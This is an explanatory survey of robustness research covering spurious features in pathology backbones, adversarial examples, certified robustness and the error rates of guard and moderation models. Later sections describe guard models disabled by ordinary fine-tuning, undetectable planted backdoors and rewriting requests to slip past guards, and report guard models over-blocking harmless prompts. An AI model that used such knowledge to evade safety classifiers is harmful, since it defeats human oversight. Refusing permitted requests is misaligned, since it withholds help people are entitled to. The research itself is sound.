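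The preference for machine-written text has the clearest link to retrieval training data, so it should be the easiest to change. Dropping supervised training altogether would make retrieval much worse. On a standard set of questions, Contriever found 71% of the relevant documents in its top ten after training on MS MARCO and only 41% before. The table of Contriever's results suggests changing the training data instead. After training on the human version of NQ320K, Contriever ranked a right document first for 56.3% of that dataset's queries, nearly as many as the 58.4% after MS MARCO. But it then ranked the human version first almost three times as often as Llama's, which is a stronger preference than the original one and in the opposite direction.

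## Why do classifiers built on large pretrained models still rely on the wrong features?

A retriever that favours documents because they repeat a name has learned a spurious feature, a property that correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't make that answer right. Classifiers also learn spurious features, and can still score well on a standard test.

### A shortcut that is right 90% of the time

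Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 tissue images to train a classifier that detects cancer. Hospital A treats cancer patients, and 900 of its images show cancer. Hospital B does routine screening, and only 100 of its images do. The laboratories use different dyes, so images from A are slightly pinker. Each image contains two usable cues. Cell shape gives the right answer 85% of the time at both hospitals, and tint shows which hospital the image came from.

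| Images | Number | Right by cell shape | Right by tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, hospital A | 900 | 765 | 900 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 100 | 85 | 0 |
| Cancer, hospital B | 100 | 85 | 0 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 900 | 765 | 900 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,700 (85%) | 1,800 (90%) |

In this dataset, the tint predicts cancer better than the look of the cells does, and a classifier that uses both is no more accurate than one that uses the tint alone. Among the images from A whose cells look healthy, 135 are cancer cases (15% of A's 900) and 85 aren't (85% of the other 100). Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the classifier's probability matches the actual frequency, so the best output for these images is a 61% probability of cancer. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier labels them all as cancer. Likewise, it labels all the images from B whose cells look cancerous as healthy, so it follows the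 tint whenever the cues disagree.

This classifier is well calibrated and gets 90% of new images right if they come from the same hospitals in the same proportions, but it is wrong about every healthy patient at A and every cancer patient at B. Its overall accuracy is still high because these two subgroups make up only a tenth of the data. If A began a screening programme and half its patients were healthy, the classifier's accuracy there would drop to 50%. Cell shape would still give the right answer for 85% of them.

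If cell shape predicted the correct label 95% of the time, the best classifier would follow it instead of the tint. But a classifier built on a pretrained backbone gets its cues from the embedding, so it is more likely to rely on tint if the backbone represents tint clearly and cell shape poorly.

### Clever Hans without labels

Developers who know about the tint can collect better-balanced labels for one classifier, but that doesn't correct the backbone, which learned to represent images before anyone chose the labels. Many backbones train by self-supervision, on tasks such as matching two crops of the same picture. This rewards a backbone for capturing any structure that recurs in the data, including traces of staining and scanning, as Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. Every classifier built on the backbone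 can inherit this flaw.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where several pretrained models give the right answer for the wrong reason. The effect is named after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioners' body language.

One experiment imitated the early months of the pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID-19 patients existed. The researchers merged a large collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which contained no COVID-19 cases, with a small one from GitHub, which had 342 positive and 193 negative images. They then trained a classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative images, was 88.6% on the full test set but 75.2%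 on the GitHub images alone. It labeled every NIH image correctly, so all of its false positives came from GitHub, where it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images. The test set contained only 25 of those negatives, so the 40% represents about ten X-rays.

To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method called BiLRP, which explains why two images have similar embeddings. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a model's output and works backwards through the layers, dividing the output among the inputs according to how much each contributed. For a pair of images x and x′, BiLRP computes

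BiLRP = Σ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′)), summed over k

Here Φₖ is the k-th number in the embedding, and ⊗ multiplies the contribution of every part of one image by that of every part of the other. The largest products show which pairs of regions make the embeddings similar. For COVID-positive X-rays, these regions contained written annotations that appeared on both images. The method didn't need labels or any record of where the images came from.

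The researchers then tested three general-purpose backbones on everyday photographs. BiLRP showed that CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because both photographs had a text logo in the corner. In photographs of fish, all three backbones responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. To measure the effect on classifiers, the researchers put a logo on every truck image, so that its presence no longer distinguished one kind of truck from another. For fish, they kept only the images with people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

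| Backbone | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Same network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects more to the training method than to the data. Text in an image helps CLIP match the image to its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching crops of the same image, and a person in the centre tends to appear in both crops. This explanation fits the table, but CLIP also learned from different data than the other two, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

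They fixed this by removing the parts of an early layer in CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on the trucks with logos returned to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original images was 85.2%. A developer can do this once for the backbone instead of separately for every classifier. However, somebody has to discover the artefact first, and a classifier that needs to read text would probably get worse.

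The researchers found a similar problem in anomaly detectors, which score how unusual an input is. One detector for factory inspection compared each product photograph with photographs of faultless products. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, image quality improved, but the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. The new method smoothed out fine-grained noise that had been raising the anomaly scores. Blurring all images before scoring them fixed most of the problem.

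### How backbones encode the hospital

Researchers have measured inherited flaws most thoroughly in pathology. To diagnose cancer, a laboratory cuts tissue into thin slices, stains them and scans each slide into a very large image. Developers divide these images into small patches and train a backbone on millions of them without labels. Other teams then use the backbone's embeddings to build classifiers for particular diagnoses. Dyes, slice thickness and scanners differ between laboratories, so patches contain traces of the laboratory they came from.

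De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public backbones on 2,000 patches from five medical centres. The patches covered five types of cancer, each in a different organ. For every patch, they found the 50 others with the closest embeddings and calculated a robustness index:

index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

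For example, if an average patch has 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. Virchow2 was the only backbone to score above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

Simple classifiers trained on the embeddings identified the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83%, depending on the backbone. The gap may partly reflect the difficulty of identifying cancer type, since some patches contain too little information to reveal the organ. But the hospital was still the easier cue for these backbones, as it was for the invented classifier above.

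An embedding can encode which hospital a patch came from without causing errors, so de Jong and colleagues traced the mistakes of a classifier built on the embeddings. The classifier gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, so each mistake can be traced to misleading neighbours, which have the wrong cancer type. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five hospitals. If the hospital made no difference, a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for every backbone, and for Phikon-v2 more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital.

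A classifier of this kind uses the whole embedding, but one with trainable weights could in principle learn to ignore the numbers that encode the hospital. De Jong and colleagues tested this with logistic regression and found that it tended to misclassify the same patches that the first method had misclassified because of their hospital. This suggests that logistic regression is also vulnerable, although the two methods could also share errors because patches with ambiguous tissue are hard for both.

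### From the backbone to the diagnosis

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that classifiers inherit the problem. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained whole-slide cancer classifiers on six frozen backbones, using four datasets that each had slides from two centres. They kept the number of training slides constant and varied how closely the diagnosis was associated with the centre. They measured this association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each diagnosis comes from only one centre. (It is 0.8 in the invented example.) V was always 0 in the test slides.

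Accuracy fell as V rose in training, across backbones and datasets. How far it fell depended on the backbone and on how the classifier combined the patches of a slide. With one method of combining patches, balanced accuracy averaged 85% for the backbone CONCH and 67% for Kaiko over the full range of V and all four datasets. Guessing would give 50%. Part of the difference between the backbones reflects how accurate they are in general, since the average includes accuracy at V = 0.

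De Jong and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard correction from genetics that estimates how each centre shifts and stretches the data, then reverses those changes. ComBat made results worse in 34 of 48 set-ups. They had expected such corrections to work poorly, because centres treat different patients and the numbers that encode the centre probably also contain some biological information.

PathoROB, a benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, extends the robustness measurements to 20 backbones and 34 medical centres. Its index differs from de Jong and colleagues' ratio:

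index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours that have the same biology but come from other centres, and OS is the number that have different biology but come from the same centre. Neighbours that share both properties or neither don't count, since they can't show which property matters more. This index runs from 0 to 1, with the balance point at 0.5, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that the 20 backbones scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Kömen and colleagues also tried standardising the colours of the images and correcting the embeddings, but performance still dropped between centres even when they did both.

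Grisi and colleagues tested 20 backbones on the same benchmark and found a weakness in the index. On its breast cancer images, only 10% to 46% of patches, depending on the backbone, had any neighbour that counted. They therefore devised a measure that covers every patch:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

The margin compares a patch's average distance to its five nearest neighbours from the same hospital with a different diagnosis and to its five nearest from other hospitals with the same diagnosis. It is negative when the same-hospital neighbours are closer. On the breast cancer images, the share of patches without a positive margin ranged from 9% for the GenBio-PathFM backbone to 99% for Hibou-L. The margin ranks backbones almost exactly as the older measure does, so its main advantage is that it shows which patches are at risk. Higher margins also predicted smaller losses of accuracy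 in classifiers trained on data where hospital and diagnosis went together, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93.

### Slides from a single hospital

Ebbert and Della Corte found a related problem within one hospital. They tested how well seven backbones graded tissue on nine prostate slides, each from a different patient. The grading included distinguishing Gleason pattern 3 from pattern 4, which affects whether doctors treat the cancer or only monitor it. Accuracy ranged from 71.5% to 79.6% when training and test patches came from the same slide, and from 47.2% to 59.7% when the test patches came from a slide outside the training set. The gap for individual backbones was between 20 and 27 percentage points.

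Embeddings also revealed which slide a patch came from 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The slide remained easy to identify with all colour removed, so standardising the stain can't solve the problem. But some of the accuracy above chance may be biological, because patches from the same slide show the same patient's tumour and should look alike.

The benchmark also suggests that a backbone need not contain as little information about origin as possible. It can represent the slide clearly and still do well if it represents the disease clearly too. HistoEncoder, trained only on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy on new slides, yet slides could also be identified most reliably from its embeddings. Virchow2, the best backbone on de Jong and colleagues' index, tied for the lowest accuracy. Nine slides are too few to settle the ranking, and HistoEncoder had the advantage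 of larger patches.

### Repairing the backbone

If the flaw is in the backbone, developers could try to correct it there. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues reported doing this for ten backbones. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every backbone improved. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81, but the older Phikon reached only 0.63.

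The change in Phikon-v2 was especially clear on breast cancer patches from five Dutch centres that weren't part of the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the embeddings clustered by centre, regardless of whether a patch contained cancer. Afterwards, they clustered largely by the presence of cancer and hardly at all by centre. Average scores on three benchmarks of practical tasks also improved. Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance, although individual backbones did slightly worse on some benchmarks.

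Other researchers could not check how the repair worked. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that by September the July paper still had no method section, and only two of the ten repaired backbones were available. It presents an open alternative, SPECTRA, which uses the public dataset PLISM. PLISM contains images of neighbouring slices of 46 types of tissue, stained in 13 ways and each scanned with seven scanners, so every location exists in 91 versions.

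SPECTRA uses the InfoNCE loss, like the text embedding models. The query is a patch in one version, and the correct match is the same location in another version. The 899 wrong answers are other locations in that second version. All 900 candidates therefore share a stain and a scanner, so recognising either does not help find the match. Training adjusts a set of added weights less than 5% the size of the backbone.

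The method raised the PathoROB index of all seven backbones tested, and most ended near 0.9. The researchers used that index to decide when to stop training, so it somewhat overstates the improvement, but average results also improved on separate tests of gene-expression prediction and slide classification. Calibration got worse for four of the seven backbones. On one set of cancer images, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. The fine-tuned backbones may have lost a shortcut that had been inflating their scores there, or they may have lost useful biological information. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. None of the tests measured diagnostic accuracy in a clinic.

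### More data and larger models

Kömen and colleagues' results are the best evidence that scale helps. Across the 20 backbones, the amount of training data correlated with robustness at 0.692, according to Ebbert and Della Corte. Two successor models in de Jong and colleagues' test fit the pattern. Virchow2 trained on about twice as many slides as Virchow and scored 1.2, compared with Virchow's 0.93. UNI2-h trained on over three times as many as UNI and scored 0.93, compared with UNI's 0.88. Filiot and colleagues attribute the greater robustness of large backbones to the diversity of their training data.

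Large backbones are also an improvement on older image networks. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve backbones with these networks under eleven realistic changes to the images, and the backbones were consistently more robust. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026), a study of soft-tissue tumours, found encouraging robustness in several backbones, particularly when the classifier's training set included a few slides with different stains, a precaution that takes little effort for any team building a classifier.

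Other comparisons show little or no benefit from scale. Phikon-v2 has more than three times as many parameters as Phikon and trained on over eleven times as many patches, yet it scored lower on de Jong and colleagues' index (0.74, compared with 0.84 for Phikon). The two were almost equal on PathoROB before fine-tuning. In the prostate benchmark, neither Virchow2 nor Phikon-v2 beat its predecessor on new slides. Yajnik and colleagues found diminishing returns from model size, with medium-sized backbones matching or beating larger ones.

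Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* that more data won't solve the problem because the fault lies in the training objective. They gave models an image patch and asked which of two others was more similar: one with the same type of tissue from another slide, or one with different tissue from the same slide. Guessing would be right half the time. On one breast cancer dataset, five pathology backbones chose the matching tissue in only 19% to 23% of cases, so they usually matched patches by slide rather than by tissue. General-purpose language models that accept images scored 35% to 46%, still below chance.

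The language models had an advantage because they were instructed to ignore differences in staining. DINOv2, an image backbone without specialised pathology training, still scored 36% without instructions. Its result also complicates the argument about objectives, because most recent pathology backbones use the training method of DINOv2 or its successor. The same method gave worse results when the training images came from pathology, which suggests that the content of the data matters too. A backbone trained on millions of patches from the same slides and laboratories has many opportunities to learn what they look like.

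This could explain why the evidence on scale is mixed. Larger datasets often include more hospitals, which helps, but more patches from the same hospitals may only make the hospital easier to recognise. The correlation across 20 backbones can't separate these effects, because the backbones also differ in size, training method and choice of images.

Virchow allows a rough comparison between adding data and choosing it carefully. The original model was trained on 1.5 million slides and scored 0.815 on PathoROB. Virchow2, which has the same architecture but was trained on 3.1 million slides, scored 0.861. SPECTRA raised the original Virchow's score to 0.890 after 150 training steps on 50 of PLISM's 91 slides.

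## How easily can a small change flip a classifier's decision?

A medical classifier that relies on a slide's tint could change its diagnosis if the laboratory switched dyes. Many image classifiers will also change their answer after an alteration too small for anyone to see, if it is carefully chosen. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. Random changes of the same size usually don't affect the answer, so a classifier can score well on ordinary tests and still have this weakness.

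### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even very simple classifiers are vulnerable. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

It picks one class if the score is above zero and the other if it is below. Suppose each input can change by at most ε. The score rises most when every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε, because all the effects then point the same way:

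largest change in score = ε · ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d| )

If a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.1, shifting every input by ε = 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1. In logistic regression, that can lower the probability of a class from 62% to 38%. If each input instead rose or fell by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and with equal-sized weights the score would typically move by only about 0.03. This gap grows with the number of inputs, and even a small photograph has thousands.

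Training on noisy images is a poor defence against adversarial examples. A handwritten-digit classifier trained by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 89.4% of them. After training with random noise, it still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the figure to 17.9%.

The sum above shows how tiny changes can have a large effect, but it doesn't fully describe deep networks, which aren't linear. Many consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together, and the linear argument could describe them fully only if an image and its adversarial version lay on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that a network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

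### Fragile features that predict the label

It also leaves open why training produces weights that such changes can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns being altered really do predict the label. They define a feature f as any number computed from the input, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With the label y equal to +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

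average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted change δ to every input:

average of [ lowest value of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

For example, suppose that ear shape helps to tell cats from dogs, with an average of 0.6, and that a small change can shift it by at most 0.1, so its worst-case average is still 0.5. A faint texture might have an average of 0.3, but if a small change can shift it by 0.5, its worst-case average is −0.2 and it points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training uses both features because both reduce the loss. Unlike the tint, the texture would keep working on photographs from a new source with a different mix of animals, but it fails when somebody alters it.

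Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph very slightly so that an ordinary classifier put it in a different class, and then changed its label to that class. To a person, the altered photographs look mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. The researchers trained a new classifier on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They did the same with a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection.

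| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same new label for every photograph in a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because the classifier can reach 43.7% only by using the faint patterns that the alterations added. If every dog in the training data is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will get every ordinary photograph of a dog wrong.

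### Features and bugs

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) summarises six comments on these experiments published in the online journal *Distill*. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each reproduced the main result. Goh also checked whether the alterations had added visible features of the new class to the photographs. He found a small effect when the new labels were random and no evidence of one when they were fixed.

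Eric Wallace got a similar result without adversarial examples, by training a model only on another model's mistakes. This suggests that the new model may simply be copying the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that copying is consistent with their explanation, because the new model could do well on real photographs only if the features it copied were useful there.

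Nakkiran objected by constructing adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. A new classifier learned nothing useful from these examples, so they look like bugs in a single network. The original researchers replied with the narrower claim that fixing such bugs would not be enough, and said they had never meant to rule bugs out.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how common each type is, using four extra copies of a network trained from different random starting points. An alteration that fools the original and also changes the copies' outputs probably exploits a predictive feature of the data. If the copies' outputs hardly change, the alteration exploits a quirk of the original. When each colour value could change by up to 3 steps out of 255, about 40% of the successful alterations hardly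 affected the copies. With up to 8 steps, only 0.2% did. A training method called sharpness-aware minimization removed many of the quirks, but the predictive features remained as easy to manipulate as before. Training on adversarial examples made those features about four times as hard to manipulate.

Some researchers trace the weakness to how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it means that activating one feature also activates others a little. If 50 features each rise by 0.1 and each overlaps by 0.2 with the direction for "cat", the network's reading for "cat" rises by 1, even if the picture contains no cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found about twice as much overlap in ordinary networks as in robust ones. *Adversarial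 Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't required.

This account may be compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training on adversarial examples makes a network drop its fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On a synthetic dataset where the researchers knew which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those features.

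Whether a classifier that uses fragile features is misaligned depends partly on whether those features count as real information about the object. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) examines that question and cites experiments in which people could often guess which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. Some of these features may therefore be less alien than they seem. The question also matters in practice because removing a predictive feature should reduce accuracy, whereas a developer can fix a bug without losing anything.

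### What robustness costs

Robust image classifiers are substantially less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. The robust model's accuracy fell to 75.3% when a standard set of attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The 98 models tested this way averaged 87.5% on unaltered photographs and 53.4% under attack. Part of the gap in accuracy on unaltered photographs arises because robust models often use older designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, they were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average, rather than 12.

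A test of this kind covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Stronger attacks have repeatedly broken proposed defences, so some researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee for any classifier. The system makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. The noise in each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if there are two classes and the winning one comes up with probability p, no change shorter than

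R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all inputs. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is 0.64.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is flat and the shift goes straight towards it. A shift of length δ then reduces the winning class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. In the example, a shift of 0.3 reduces it from 90% to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) restates this as a limit of 1/σ on how much Φ⁻¹(p) can change per unit of distance, however erratic the original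 classifier is.

The linear example changes each of 1,000 inputs by 0.01. That change has a length of 0.32, so this certificate would cover it. Changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, which is well beyond what the certificate covers.

More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Smoothing also has to run the classifier many times for each decision. Because it estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports making certification almost ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with calculation.

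The main alternative is to design a network whose score can't change faster than a known rate K. The certified radius is then the score's distance from the decision threshold divided by K, which can be computed without sampling. Such networks used to be small because the constraint made them hard to train. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters. The table compares LipNeXt's best results with earlier ones.

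| Model | Data | Length of change | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | up to 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Proof |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | up to 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Proof |
| Most robust model in VanillaBench | CIFAR-10 | up to 1.74 (8/255 per value) | 93.6% | 75.3% | Attacks tried |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | up to 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Proof |
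| LipNeXt | ImageNet | up to 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Proof |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | up to 1 | 57% | 37% | Proof, with high probability |

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is high for very short changes but falls quickly as they get longer. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, even the largest LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy below 25% for changes of length 1. Smoothing did better in 2019, but it needed more computation per decision.

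### Why guarantees are weaker for text

Gaussian noise can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't be added to text, because tokens are discrete and texts differ in length. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) instead deletes tokens at random, and measures its certificates by the number of tokens someone could insert, delete or replace. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and substitutes similar ones.

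In the simplest version of the deletion method, every token has the same probability q of disappearing. Suppose someone replaces r tokens. With probability qʳ, all r of them disappear, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. If the original label came up with probability p, it therefore still comes up with a probability of at least

p − (1 − qʳ)

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.95, this is 0.54 for five replacements and 0.48 for six, so the certificate covers five. But the classifier must get the label right 95% of the time while seeing only a tenth of the text. That might work for a post of 200 tokens, but a post of ten would usually shrink to one or two. Huang and colleagues therefore adjust the deletion rate to the length of the text. They report certificates that cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than earlier methods. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary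 of 50,000, this is equivalent to about five more replacements, because each one multiplies the number of possible texts by up to ten million.

The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning changes. Deleting "not" from "do not hurt him" is one edit, and it may change which label is correct. If it does, a certificate that covers the edit guarantees a wrong answer for one of the two sentences. Someone trying to get a request past a guard model can also rewrite the whole request, which takes far more than five edits. The useful evidence for guard models therefore comes mainly from measured error rates.

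### Change without an attacker

A decision can also flip when the text stays the same but the underlying model changes. Some developers train a small classifier on a large model's embeddings and keep using it after they update the large model, which may then embed the same text differently. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that a shift of about one degree in the embeddings is enough to ruin such a classifier.

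In one experiment, researchers used two Qwen models to embed 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic. They scaled each embedding to a length of 1 and trained a logistic regression to detect toxicity. To imitate an update, they added random noise with σ = 0.02 to the test embeddings and rescaled them. ROC-AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Average confidence fell by only 14%, and the classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors, so a developer who monitored only confidence could miss the failure. Confidence can stay high because noise can change the sign of a score without moving it closer to zero. If a score moves from 2 to −2, for example, the classifier goes from 88% confident in one answer to 88% confident in the other.

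However, this noise turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, not one. The one-degree figure would be right if 0.02 were the length of the whole shift, but the paper's formula adds separate noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The noise therefore has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, and random noise is nearly at right angles to the embedding. A typical entry in an embedding of this size is only about 0.03, so the noise added to each entry is more than half as large as the entry itself. The experiment shows that a large random disturbance can ruin a classifier while leaving it confident, which is much less surprising than the headline claim.

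The researchers also tried moving every embedding by the same vector. Here σ is the length of the whole shift, so 0.02 does correspond to about one degree. But a shared shift adds nearly the same amount to every score from a linear classifier, so it should hardly affect which comments score higher. Yet the paper reports that ROC-AUC fell to around 50% for every type of shift at the largest sizes tested. Its formulas don't explain that result, and the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The paper's claim that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate is also uncertain, because the tuned model was larger than the untuned one.

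None of the shifts came from a real update, and Sahoo and colleagues list the size of real shifts as an open question. Other studies have changed actual models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* describes fine-tuning three guard models on entirely harmless data, as a developer might to specialise them. One, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of the time to never refusing. Here the fine-tuning changed the guard itself, rather than the backbone under an old classifier, but the result shows that an ordinary update can disable a safety classifier without an attacker.

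*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) found that some modifications to a model's safety training collapse the internal separation between harmful and harmless content, some rotate it, and others leave it intact. A classifier trained before a rotation could fail afterwards, but a retrained one would work. Retraining would help little after a collapse, because the classifier would have little separation to learn from. The study's scanning tool correctly classified only 10 of 14 models, so it can't replace re-testing the classifier on labelled examples after an update. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain training methods someone could deliberately plant a flaw that nobody could detect, even with full access to the model and its training data.

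## What do moderation and guard models get wrong, and who bears the errors?

Guard and moderation models can make thousands of mistakes a day even when no one is attacking them, because they screen so many messages and so few of those are harmful. Some people have harmless messages blocked, and others are hurt by the harmful messages that get through. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how many people are in either group.

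### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a classifier screens 10 million messages, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless messages | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 108,900 flags are right, a precision of about 8%. With r for recall, f for the false positive rate and h for the share of messages that are harmful, the general formula is

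precision = r · h / ( r · h + f · (1 − h) )

The same classifier would have 99% precision and an F1 of 94 on a benchmark where half the messages are harmful, but its F1 on these 10 million messages is 15.

Catching more of the harmful messages would hardly help, because only 9% of flags would be correct even if the model caught them all. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%, and the rate would have to fall below about 0.09% for most flags to be correct.

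Low precision matters less if a flag only sends the message to a person for review. But checking 108,900 flagged messages at 30 seconds each would take about 900 hours, so operators have a strong incentive to let the classifier's decision stand.

### Similar scores, different mistakes

Two guard models with the same F1 can block very different shares of harmless prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, with twelve others. The table gives F1 averaged over six test sets and the share of PHTest prompts blocked. PHTest is a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

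| Guard model | Average F1 | Harmless PHTest prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 12.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 23.0% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 83.2 | 19.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 19.8% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 82.3 | 26.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 5.2% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 70.1 | 72.1% |

WildGuard and LLaDA-Guard have nearly the same F1 score, but WildGuard blocks almost twice as many of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 blocks far fewer than either, probably because it flags fewer prompts of every kind. PHTest is deliberately hard, so none of these models would block a tenth of ordinary traffic, but people who ask about pests, medicines or crime novels are likely to be refused more often than other users.

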